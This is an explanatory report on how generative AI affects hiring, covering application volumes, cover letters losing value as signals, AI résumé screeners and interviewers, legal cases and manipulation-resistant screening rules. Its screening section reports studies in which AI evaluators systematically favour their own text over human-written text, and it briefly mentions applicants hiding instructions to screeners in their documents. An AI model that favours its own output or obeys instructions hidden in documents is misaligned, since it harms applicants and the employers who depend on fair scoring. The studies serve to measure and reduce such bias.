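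Data from 2026 have the same problem. According to Huntr's *The Q1 2026 Job Search Trends Report* (2026), users of its job-tracking tool who sent 11 to 20 applications in a quarter got interviews from 9.25 per cent of their applications. The rate was 4.65 per cent for those who sent 51 to 100 and 2.58 per cent for those who sent more than 100. Huntr, which sells a tool for tailoring résumés, advises people to send fewer, better applications.

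That advice doesn't follow from the rates, because the extra applications still produce interviews, though fewer and fewer. At those rates, 15 applications lead to about 1.4 interviews, 75 to about 3.5 and 150 to about 3.9. The people in each group also differ, since those who find a job after 15 applications stop there, while those who keep getting rejected go on to send 100. Users also record their own interviews, and Huntr says they almost certainly under-report them.

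An experiment could avoid this selection problem by giving some jobseekers an automatic application service at random. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) describes the closest trial, which tested writing help. Among nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market, those who received help with their résumés were 8 per cent more likely to get hired. This is good evidence that better writing helps the individual jobseeker, but the trial did not test the effect of sending more applications.

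### Invented candidates

Some applicants invent an identity or pose as someone else. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced indictments over a scheme to place North Koreans in remote IT jobs at American companies. That December, Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024.

The research firm Gartner forecasts that by 2028 about one in four applicants could be fake, though The Star's account gives no current rate for comparison. Perry says that fraudulent applications are adding to volume but doesn't say how many there are, and Ashby sells software to detect them. An invented candidate can do more damage than an unsuitable one, because a fraudster can tailor the CV to pass the screen.

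### Cheap job posts

Employers can also use AI to produce text with little effort. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) ran a field experiment in an online labour market, offering AI-written first drafts of job posts to a random half of new employers. Those employers were 19 per cent more likely to post a job and spent 44 per cent less time writing, but the number of matches didn't increase. The average post was therefore about 16 per cent less likely to lead to a match.

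The extra posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring, and the AI drafts were more generic and less informative. A detailed post used to signal that an employer was serious about hiring, because one who wasn't wouldn't bother to write it. Wiles told MIT Sloan that AI breaks this link. The AI-drafted posts were all about the same length, and the ones employers had spent the least time on attracted more applicants.

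The experiment ran in one online market in mid-2023, so its exact numbers may not carry over to ordinary employers. But Greenhouse reports that one in three openings in its 2026 American data closed without a hire. Some of those employers may have tried to hire and found nobody, while others may never have seriously intended to fill the job. Applicants can't easily tell the difference from the advertisement, which gives them another reason to apply to many jobs.

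## How AI writing weakens the cover letter as a signal

Applicants' letters have lost value as a signal in the same way as employers' AI-drafted job posts. The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace where employers post one-off jobs and workers bid for them. Each bid consists of a price and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes the proposal for them. Employers can't see who used the button, but the site records who did, as well as when each worker opened the job post and submitted the bid.

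Two economics papers analyse those records. *Making Talk Cheap*, by Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, compares coding jobs before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *Signaling in the Age of AI*, by Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye, focuses on the months around the launch of the button.

### What a tailored letter was worth

Galdin and Silbert use 61,000 jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications they received. To measure tailoring, they had a language model compare proposals with the job post and score each one 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions are about tailoring, such as whether the worker has read the details and understands how complex the task is. The other four are about general quality, such as clear English and evidence of relevant experience. The tailoring questions count double, and a proposal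 gets zero on them if it is more than 96 per cent identical to another by the same worker. The total runs from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

They measure effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the submission of the application. Before ChatGPT, the average was only about a minute and a half. The measure is missing or implausible for about 40 per cent of applications from that period. This often seems to be because workers used software to read job posts without opening them on the site.

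Before ChatGPT, employers favored workers who tailored their proposals. Raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation, or about 3 points, improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, when bids averaged $149. This estimate adjusts for workers' reputations and countries, and for how quickly they found the post. When Galdin and Silbert split the score in two, they found that employers valued the tailoring part, while the general-quality part made no detectable difference.

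It made sense for employers to pay $26 for a customised paragraph because it helped them predict the quality of the work. The same worker scored higher on proposals they spent longer writing. Among workers who were hired, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert found that controlling for effort, with other characteristics already held constant, reduced this association by about 40 per cent. Employers couldn't see effort directly, so they used the proposal as a signal of it, much as employers in Spence's model use education.

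### What changed after the tools arrived

Proposals written with the AI writing button had an average tailoring score of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. By the spring and summer of 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring was worth $14.85. Scores had also spread out by then, so the value of a single point had fallen by almost two-thirds. A higher score no longer predicted that a job would get a five-star rating.

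Effort was still informative about a worker, but employers could no longer judge it from the text. Among proposals drafted with the AI writing button, those that took longer had lower scores. Galdin and Silbert find that scores vary more than before, so employers can still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they can infer much less about the worker from the difference.

Cui and colleagues study 5.8 million bids on 114,000 web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They score how well each letter is tailored, from 0 to 1, by comparing its words with those in the job post and giving more weight to unusual words. Style doesn't affect the score. For one job, a letter that ended "Plz chat now bro!" scored 0.34 because it mentioned the right features, while a fluent letter that would have suited almost any job scored 0.001.

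They measured the button's effect by comparing how tailoring changed among workers with and without access to it. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect, but workers with access used the button for only about 19 per cent of their bids. The estimated effect on those bids is 1.31 standard deviations.

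OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks before the button appeared, which complicates the comparison because the two groups may have taken it up at different rates. Cui and colleagues assume that GPT-4's effect had settled within a month. The workers with access to the button were also far more active, making about 19 bids per active week, compared with 2 for those without it. The tailoring result holds even if the two groups' trends would have differed fairly widely without the button. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning that the employer opened a private chat, by 5 per cent, but that result does not hold if the trends would have differed that much. It is therefore unclear whether the button helped the people who had it.

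Access to the AI writing tool narrowed the differences between workers' cover letters. A worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained about half as much from access as the average worker. After the tool's launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

These last figures compare the whole market before and after the launch, without a control group, so other events in the spring of 2023 could have contributed. Some details do point to AI. The link weakened in the first month and stayed weak. It weakened by 51 per cent among employers who had previously hired on the site and by 28.5 per cent among those who hadn't, perhaps because the first group knew what letters used to look like. It weakened by 70 per cent for letters written with the button and by 36 per cent for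 the rest, some of which probably came from ChatGPT. Even so, people who still wrote their own letters seem to have benefited less from them than before.

Before the launch, roughly 6 per cent of bids got a callback, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the tailoring of the cover letter raised that chance by about half a percentage point. The 52 per cent fall in this modest effect matters, but callbacks already depended mostly on other factors.

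Workers can still put effort into an AI draft, but more than three-quarters of the letters written with the button were sent within a minute. When workers spent about three minutes longer on a letter than they usually did, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44 per cent. Cui and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, since people probably spend longer on jobs that suit them.

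### A simulated market without letters

The most quoted results from Galdin and Silbert, about who gets hired when letters carry no information, come from a simulation. The pair built a model of the site, fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, and then removed the letters' information from it.

In the model, each worker has two hidden traits: ability and cost, which is the lowest pay they would accept for the job. Ability lowers the marginal cost of effort on a proposal, which is e/exp(a), where e is the effort already spent and a is ability. Workers keep writing until the marginal cost of effort equals what more effort would add to their expected gain.

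Suppose that for two workers another minute spent on a proposal would add 6 cents to the expected gain from applying. One stops after one minute and the other after four. Each stops when a further minute would cost 6 cents, so for any given length of proposal, the second worker's time must cost a quarter as much as the first's. The model therefore treats the second worker as more able. It infers costs from bids similarly, by finding the cost that would make the observed bid the worker's best choice. It then estimates what employers could learn about ability from a proposal's score, and how much they were willing to pay for it.

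The estimates suggest that a worker at the 80th percentile of ability was worth $97 more to employers than one at the 20th. Characteristics that employers could see without reading the proposal, such as country and reputation, accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in this ability. The correlation between a proposal's score and ability was 0.55.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with proposals that took no effort to write and gave employers no useful information. Workers competed on price alone, and employers judged them by their bids and visible characteristics.

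| Simulated outcome | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of workers in the top fifth by ability | Down 19% |
| Hiring of workers in the bottom fifth by ability | Up 14% |
| Average wage | Down 5% |
| Jobs filled | Down 1.5% |
| Workers' total gain | Down 4% |
| Employers' total gain | Up less than 1% |
| Total gain for both sides | Down 1% |

More able workers do badly in this market partly because they tend to have higher costs, probably since they have better alternatives. The correlation between ability and cost is weak, at 0.19, but it means more able workers often can't compete by bidding lower. Workers with both high ability and high costs suffer most, and employers hire them 24 per cent less often. Employers end up with less able workers but pay them less, so they are about as well off overall.

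The results depend heavily on what "ability" means. Galdin and Silbert infer it from the time workers chose to spend on proposals, which assumes that workers who find this effort worthwhile are more able. The link between effort and five-star ratings supports that assumption but doesn't prove it. The model also implies that more than a quarter of workers would pay to be hired. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to workers wanting to build a reputation, a motive the model doesn't include.

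The simulation is also more extreme than the data because it removes all the information in proposals, while employers in 2024 still behaved as if a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring was worth $14.85. The average winning bid fell from $113 to $108 after ChatGPT's release, which is close to the simulated drop. But the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63 over the same period, and the added competition alone could have lowered bids.

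### Why both studies can be right

Cui and colleagues found no detectable change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work. Bids and winning bids also stayed stable. These results seem to conflict with a simulation in which wages fall by 5 per cent and the best workers lose a fifth of their jobs.

The simulated change in jobs filled is small, though, even when letters lose all their value. In the real market, the link between letters and callbacks had weakened by about half. The comparison also starts seven weeks after ChatGPT came out, when letters had already begun to lose value, according to Galdin and Silbert's data. If letters had lost half their information, wages might have fallen by two or three per cent, which would be easy to miss in weekly averages over five months.

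The large simulated effects are on who gets hired, which market totals don't measure. If an employer hires a weaker programmer than it would have chosen a year earlier, the job still counts as filled. Cui and colleagues can't observe which worker the employer would otherwise have hired. Galdin and Silbert can estimate this only with their model, and they can't show that hired workers actually became less able after ChatGPT.

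Both studies found that tailoring became less informative, but neither independently confirms the other, because they use data from the same website and some of the same months. Freelancer.com limits how many bids a member can make, which may be why the button didn't cause a large increase in applications. Employers there can also see ratings from previous clients. Less informative letters could do more harm where employers have neither protection.

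### When help with writing informs

A well-written application can also help simply because it is easier to understand. Wiles and colleagues tried to separate this *clarity view* from the *signalling view*, in which good writing matters because it reveals ability. In their résumé experiment, writing help led to more hires. If the help had hidden a useful signal, employers should have been disappointed by the people they hired.

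The experiment ran on an online labour market in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT. When new members wrote their profiles, which served as résumés, a randomly chosen half had software that underlined errors and suggested corrections but didn't write the text for them. About 3.3 per cent of those with the software found work in their first month, compared with 3.1 per cent of those without it. The two groups sent the same number of applications and asked for the same pay, so the difference came from employers' choices.

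Employers gave the workers they hired an average rating of 8.84 out of 10 in both groups. Hired workers who had received help also earned 8.4 per cent more per hour, a borderline statistically significant difference. If employers had been tricked into overpaying for weaker workers, they should have rated the workers who had received help lower.

Wiles and colleagues calculate that they would probably have noticed if the extra hires had been 0.2 standard deviations worse than the others. That looks optimistic, because only about 7 per cent of the hires in the helped group were extra. If employers had rated all of those a full point lower, the group's average would have dropped by 0.07, which is within its margin of error. The ratings therefore rule out widespread disappointment but provide little evidence about the people hired because of the software.

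*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) presents a general model in which applicants' access to generative AI can make evaluators choose better or worse, depending on how it changes experts' material compared with non-experts'. The paper also reports experiments in hiring and start-up investing, which Cui and colleagues cite as evidence that generative AI can make screening less accurate.

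A small example shows the condition. An employer has to choose between one suitable and one unsuitable applicant. It picks the one with the convincing letter, and tosses a coin if both letters are convincing or neither is. If suitable applicants write convincing letters with probability p and unsuitable ones with probability q, the employer picks the right person with probability

1/2 + (p − q)/2.

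| | Suitable applicants with convincing letters | Unsuitable applicants with convincing letters | Employer picks the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| Help that corrects the writing | 80% | 25% | 77.5% |
| Help that writes the letter | 95% | 90% | 52.5% |

Both kinds of help improve everyone's letters. Help makes the employer's choice more accurate if it raises p more than q, and less accurate if it raises q more.

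The spelling software and Freelancer.com's button both helped the weakest writers most, but the consequences seem to have differed, probably because weak writing meant different things in the two settings. More than 80 per cent of the jobseekers in the résumé experiment were in countries where English isn't the native language. A good designer in one of those countries may well make spelling mistakes, so correcting them removes noise and lets the employer see the designer's experience. On Freelancer.com, a generic letter suggested little effort, which predicted worse results. When the button made those letters look attentive, employers lost useful information.

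That reading also fits the finding that employers on Freelancer.com paid for tailoring but not, to any detectable degree, for general quality. It is still an interpretation, because the experiments used different sites and tools. The same chatbot can provide both kinds of help. One applicant might ask it to correct the grammar in a description of ten years' experience, while another asks it to write something that fits the advertisement, and the employer may not be able to tell which kind of help each applicant had.

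### Who loses when employers turn to track records

As letters became less useful, employers relied more on workers' reputations, which on Freelancer.com come from past jobs and reviews. Galdin and Silbert estimate that before ChatGPT, an increase of one standard deviation in reputation was worth $27.96 to an employer, about the same as an equivalent increase in tailoring. In the 2024 data it was worth $46.24, more than three times as much as tailoring. Part of this increase may be due to the number of applications, because an employer with 63 of them has more reason to start at the top of the list, which the site sorts mainly by reputation.

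Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22 per cent after the button launched. A reputation score 0.2 higher went with a callback chance about 1.2 percentage points higher before the launch and about 1.4 points higher afterwards. The link between reputation and final offers didn't change noticeably, so the shift seems to affect whom employers talk to more than whom they then choose.

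Newcomers have no reputation to show employers. In Galdin and Silbert's data, 71 per cent of the workers who applied before ChatGPT had never been hired on the site, as had 84 per cent of those who applied afterwards. Their model suggests that even before ChatGPT, employers valued a worker with a high reputation $87 more than an otherwise similar newcomer, for jobs that typically paid about $113. Employers valued newcomers slightly less than workers with low reputations.

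Newcomers can't easily wait for employers to find them. On the site that Wiles and colleagues studied, new members almost never appeared when employers searched for workers, because the search ranked people by their history on the site. Newcomers therefore had to apply for jobs, competing on the text of the application or on price. If the text counts for less, they have to compete more on price. This favors people who can afford to build a record by doing a few jobs for very little, which those who need the money straight away may not be able to do.

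AI writing hurts some newcomers more than others. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, hiring rates changed much more within groups of workers who share visible characteristics than between those groups. Able newcomers lose the chance to stand out, and some of the work they would have won goes to weaker newcomers whom employers used to be able to identify. But the simulation holds employers' direct preference for reputation at its level before ChatGPT. Reputation seems to have become more valuable since then, so newcomers as a group have probably done worse than the simulation suggests.

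The problem could be greater outside freelance work. Cui and colleagues point out that first-time jobseekers and university applicants may have few signals that could replace their writing. Employers who no longer trust a graduate's letter may rely instead on the name of the university or a recommendation from someone they know, and both favour people who already have advantages. Galdin and Silbert suggest more short trial contracts, so that employers can judge newcomers by their work. These trials are easiest for small jobs like those on Freelancer.com. For a permanent post, a trial may require someone to leave a secure job without knowing whether the new one will last.

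## How AI screeners and interviewers judge applicants

An employer that no longer trusts cover letters still has to narrow several hundred applications to a handful of interviews. Many large employers now use an AI agent for part of that screening, and applicants often can't tell which part.

### From the form to the shortlist

Most applicants start with eligibility questions, such as whether they may work in the country or can do night shifts. The employer decides what happens after a wrong answer, and a simple rule without AI can end the application there. Software then copies the contents of the CV into fields for job titles, dates and qualifications. If it attaches the dates to the wrong jobs, the mistake carries into every later step. A scoring tool compares the fields, or the whole text, with the job description and ranks the applicants. Finally, a recruiter reads the list, usually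 from the top, and decides whom to contact.

More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, which offers several tools for scoring applicants. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about a lawsuit against the company, describes three. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch searches past applicants for people who might suit a current one. Workday says each customer switches these tools on and configures them, so two employers using them may treat the same CV differently.

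A match score can also measure something other than suitability. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 works on recruitment AI, points out that records of recruiters' behaviour mix up who was qualified, whom recruiters liked and whom they happened to see. For example, an applicant ranked 200th by an old system might get no clicks because no recruiter scrolled that far. A new system that learns from those clicks may treat the missing clicks as a lack of interest in similar applicants.

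### Whether software rejects people by itself

Figures on AI use in hiring conflict, and none of them shows how often a rejection goes out without a person's approval. They therefore don't support the general claim, which many jobseekers believe, that software rejects most CVs before anyone reads them. Workday told a court that most of its customers never used the skills-matching tool, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, but it was defending itself at the time.

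PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines, does reject some applicants automatically. It gives online applicants an engagement score based on how much detail they enter, and screens out anyone below a threshold. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, describe this as the main filter before the interview. The score rewards effort more than ability, and an applicant agent could supply the detail in seconds.

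Ranking can have the same effect without anyone deciding to reject an applicant, because no one reads the applications far down the list or sends those applicants a refusal. So it matters a great deal whether the score depends on anything besides suitability.

### Self-preference in résumé scoring

An AI screener's judgment may depend partly on which AI system wrote the text. *Self-preference* is a language model's tendency to score its own text above equivalent text by others. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for it with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They removed the executive summary, the short paragraph at the top, and had each model write a new one from the rest of the résumé. Then they asked the same model which summary was stronger, the original or its own.

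Bias here is the difference between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one. Adjusted for length, tone and other features of the text, GPT-4o's bias was 82 percentage points, which means it would pick its own summary about 91 per cent of the time and the human one 9 per cent. The other large models had biases of at least 67 points, while the smallest ones had little or none.

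Better writing could still explain some of this preference, because statistical controls can't capture everything that makes a paragraph clear. Xu and colleagues asked people to judge a small sample of the pairs. The three models they checked kept choosing their own summaries even where the human judges preferred the original. Preferences between one model's text and another's were weaker and less consistent, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

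The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each run took five candidates and entered each of them twice, once with the human summary and once with the evaluator's own, and the evaluator had to choose four of the ten résumés. Without bias, each version should have won two places on average. Instead, the AI versions were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. If those figures are ratios, the human versions won about 1.8 places in the mildest case and 1.5 in the most severe. (Xu and colleagues elsewhere use "more likely" for differences in percentage points, which would make the gap larger.)

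They also tried two remedies. In one, they told the evaluator to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text. In the other, they had it vote in a panel with two small models that showed little self-preference.

| Bias towards own summaries, in percentage points | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61 | 30 | 60 |
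| Panel of three | 30 | 23 | 29 |

The panel reduces the bias most, but part of that reduction may come from noise. If two panel members tossed coins, a bias of 82 would fall to 41, because the coins would agree half the time and decide the outcome at random. The panel is less biased, but it doesn't necessarily pick better candidates.

### When the screener also sees the CV

Xu's evaluators saw only the two summaries, whereas a real screener would normally have the whole CV. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested what difference the CV makes. They matched 50 real CVs to each of ten job advertisements, and eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate. Nine of those models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together. Each score was repeated four times,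 for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

When evaluators saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidates, and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below. When evaluators also saw the CV, the largest average advantage of any writing model fell to 0.12 points. By comparison, the stronger half of the candidates outscored the weaker half by 2.25 points on their CVs alone. The choice of writing model therefore makes little difference to the typical candidate.

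Which chatbot wrote the letter matters more to people near the cut-off. In another test, Pagan and colleagues ranked 50 candidates by CV, then gave letters by Llama-3.1-8B to the top 25 and letters by DeepSeek V3.2 to the rest. They counted how many of the first group fell out of the top 25. In this pairing, which was the worst, the mismatch pushed out about 1.8 of them. But about two fell out even when the same model wrote everyone's letter, which Pagan and colleagues attribute to noise in the scoring. So for someone near the cut-off, inconsistent scoring is about as big a risk as having the wrong chatbot.

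The evaluators gave the most credit to letters whose content closely matched the job advertisement, followed by letters that were easy to read. After Pagan and colleagues accounted for measurable features like these, which model had written a letter explained almost nothing more about how it was rated. Gatekeeper agents may therefore keep rewarding tailored letters even though tailoring now takes almost no effort.

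Many applicants who can't pay for a leading model could use the free version of a hosted chatbot, so Pagan and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they worry that these applicants will have to run a weak model on their own computer. The gap between people who use AI and people who don't may be more important, but their experiment can't measure it because an AI wrote every letter. Xu and colleagues compared human and AI text but didn't show the evaluator the CV. Neither experiment shows how much a person loses by writing their own application when the screener can also see their work history.

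Both experiments also leave out most of what happens in real hiring. Pagan's candidates hadn't applied for the jobs, no recruiter judged how good they were, and nobody reviewed the shortlist. A commercial screening product may also work differently from a general model with a short prompt. The 23 to 60 per cent advantage therefore doesn't measure what applicants gain in the job market. It may still encourage them to use AI, because even a small chance of a better score is worth the little effort it takes. Some applicants have also tried hiding instructions to the screening system in their documents.

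### AI interviewers

Interviews give employers information that isn't in a résumé, but recruiters have time to interview only a limited number of applicants. AI interviewers let employers interview more. The evidence about them is better than the evidence about AI résumé screening because Jabarian and Henkel tested an AI interviewer on real applicants.

Between March and June 2025, PSG randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications for entry-level customer service jobs. About 60 per cent went to an AI voice agent called Anna, 20 per cent went to a human recruiter, and the rest could choose between the two. Anna told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the hiring decision. Anna and the recruiters used the same guide of up to 14 topics and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A human recruiter reviewed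 the interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

Recruiters made offers to 8.70 per cent of the applicants assigned to a human interviewer and 9.73 per cent of those assigned to Anna, the AI interviewer. Applicants assigned to Anna were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay for at least a month. Nearly half of the firm's recruiters who were surveyed had predicted that Anna's recruits would be less likely to stay, and only 13 per cent had predicted that they would be more likely to.

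Recruiters knew which interviews Anna had conducted, and they may have judged those more leniently than the ones they conducted themselves. Leniency alone should have produced weaker recruits, but among applicants who accepted an offer, those assigned to Anna were 6 per cent more likely to start and 6 per cent more likely to last a month. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that these recruits were no less productive. The transcripts suggest that Anna was a little more thorough and consistent, with 42 per cent of its interviews counting as comprehensive, against 39 per cent of the recruiters'.

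PSG's clients needed a steady supply of staff, so recruiters hired anyone they judged to be above a certain standard. Better information could therefore lead to more offers. If there were only ten places, the same interviewer could change who got them but not how many people were hired. Jabarian says voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* He took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.

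The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5 per cent of applicants ended theirs because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7 per cent of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review Anna's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. When applicants could choose, 78 per cent chose Anna, although Anna phoned those who hadn't decided in time and explained how it worked before asking them to choose. Those who chose Anna had lower test scores on average. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that offering a choice helps firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced applicants.

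Cheap interviews also shift work onto applicants. If an employer invites 1,000 people to a 15-minute AI interview and a half-hour test, they spend up to 750 hours on one vacancy, while the employer's costs barely rise. Many people don't accept. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers advertised four real jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. They suggest that completing the interview might signal a stronger preference for the job because it takes effort. It could equally reflect who has free time or is comfortable talking to an AI.

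Recorded interviews, in which applicants answer set questions without a live interviewer, seem to be particularly unpopular. For *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) analysed about 18,000 Reddit posts and comments and interviewed 17 people. Applicants described feeling devalued by rigid questions and a lack of acknowledgement, and neurodivergent people reported feeling excluded. Some applicants used workarounds because they thought the process was unfair. Complaints of disrespect made up 38 per cent of the material from a forum called recruitinghell but only 14 per cent of that from a career guidance forum, so these percentages are weak evidence about applicants in general. In a follow-up experiment with 180 people, letting applicants edit their answers improved their sense of control.

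### Real people who look like machines

An employer could instead try to detect AI-written applications and discard them. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 700 with AI-written letters and 300 with their own. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the AI letters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would remove 630 people who used AI and 15 who didn't. Nearly all the flags are correct, but those 15 people can't easily prove that they wrote their own letters, and they may never learn why they were rejected. Other employers that use the same detector may reject them too, because it will probably flag their writing style again.

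Style is an unreliable sign of AI authorship, particularly in cover letters. All eleven models in Pagan's experiment wrote in much the same formal, relentlessly positive style. People also write cover letters like that, often because someone taught them to.

Many applications are also written partly by a person and partly by AI. When Xu and colleagues had models polish the original summaries instead of replacing them, most evaluator models still preferred the versions they had polished themselves. A detector that flags any trace of AI would not distinguish applicants who used it to correct their grammar from those who used it to invent a career.

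If a detector wrongly labels an application "probably AI" and passes that label to a scoring agent, the label itself might also change the score. Pagan and colleagues cite research in which attaching a model's name to a text shifted evaluators' preferences by up to 50 per cent, regardless of who wrote it.

The problem persists in interviews, where a nervous person reading from notes can sound a lot like someone reading out a chatbot's answers. Sakib and colleagues cite evidence that human and AI raters both struggle to spot deceptive self-presentation in recorded interviews. Some applicants invent their identities, so employers need some way to check who they are dealing with, but unnatural prose or speech is weak evidence of a false identity.

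### Who answers to the law

Employers that use AI in hiring have far more legal duties than applicants who use it. In the United States, an employer may be liable for a screening method that disadvantages people of a particular race, sex or age, even if nobody intended it. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*. In the European Union, data protection law limits decisions that significantly affect someone and are made by software alone, and it gives online recruiting without human involvement as an example. Employers therefore have a legal reason to keep a person in the process.

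Applicants remain responsible for lies, and the companies that run applicant agents have to protect their users' data. But discrimination law doesn't restrict which employers an applicant's agent approaches, and an applicant who sends 500 applications generally doesn't have to compensate employers for the time they spend reading them. An applicant agent can therefore become more aggressive without much legal risk, while an employer that responds with stricter automatic screening increases its own legal risk.

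*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, may decide how far that risk extends to the companies that supply screening software. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. But it accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly handed over part of their usual work of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

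Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim against Workday together. More than 15,000 people have since joined. Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, according to HR Dive.

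In September 2026 the applicants asked to bring their age, sex, disability and race claims as a class action, saying that cost and complexity make individual lawsuits unrealistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). According to the employment lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the applicants argue that Workday applies common screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide for everyone at once whether the tools disadvantage a group. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and also asked the court to break up the existing group of age claimants. It says it made no hiring decisions and that its three tools came from two different companies and learned from different data.

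Judge Rita Lin is due to hear arguments about the class action in March 2027. The court hasn't yet decided whether the tools discriminate. If Workday wins this stage, applicants may have to sue separately over scores they have never seen.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on hiring systems before anyone sues. It classifies automated hiring tools as high-risk, so they must go through a conformity assessment. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Existing discrimination and data protection laws apply in the meantime.

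Neither system is well suited to dealing with self-preference. As Pagan and colleagues point out, people who use a different chatbot from the screener's aren't a legally protected group, and guidance on the AI Act doesn't yet address this kind of bias. But if older applicants use AI less often, a screener that favours AI-written text could also disadvantage people by age. An audit that compared results by age could reveal that disadvantage without showing that writing style caused it.

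## Screening rules for applicants who can manipulate their materials

An employer that can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a letter can still decide how much letters count, whom to ask for one and what to check in person. Economists and computer scientists have worked out rules for these choices, mostly using models and with very little testing on real applicants.

### How much weight to give a score

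Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study people who differ both in quality and in how readily they game the measure used to decide their treatment. If everyone games the measure equally, it remains just as informative, because adding 20 points to every score leaves the order unchanged. If some people game it more than others, a high score may reflect quality, gaming or both.

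Suppose an employer wants starting pay to match what each recruit is worth, which is £40,000 for weaker applicants and £60,000 for stronger ones. The two groups are equally common, and without gaming, weaker applicants score 40 and stronger ones score 60. Half of each group can game the score, and they do so in proportion to how much each point raises pay. They add 20 points if each point raises pay by £1,000, and 10 if it raises pay by £500. The employer keeps average pay at £50,000.

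| Applicant | Right pay | Score at £1,000 a point | Pay | Score at £590 a point | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, can't game | £40,000 | 40 | £30,000 | 40 | £40,600 |
| Weaker, can game | £40,000 | 60 | £50,000 | 52 | £47,600 |
| Stronger, can't game | £60,000 | 60 | £50,000 | 60 | £52,400 |
| Stronger, can game | £60,000 | 80 | £70,000 | 72 | £59,400 |

At £1,000 a point, the weaker applicant who games and the stronger one who doesn't both score 60. Everyone's pay is £10,000 too high or too low, which is no more accurate than ignoring the scores and paying everyone £50,000. At £590 a point, applicants game less and everyone's pay is closer to what it should be.

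An employer that kept updating the weight to fit its latest data would settle at about £680 a point, where its average squared error is a tenth larger than at £590. Frankel and Kartik show that the best weight is lower than the one such an employer settles on. The lower weight is hard to maintain because the scores are more informative at £590 a point, so an analyst who studied them would recommend raising the weight to about £740, which would bring the gaming back.

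An employer might announce that the written application counts for 10 points out of 100, and then stick to that even if letters turn out to predict performance. This works only if applicants adjust to that employer's rule. A small firm whose applicants send the same polished CV to hundreds of employers would lose information without reducing the gaming. Frankel and Kartik similarly point out that a bank puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors if it alone underuses credit data.

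### Why the record takes over

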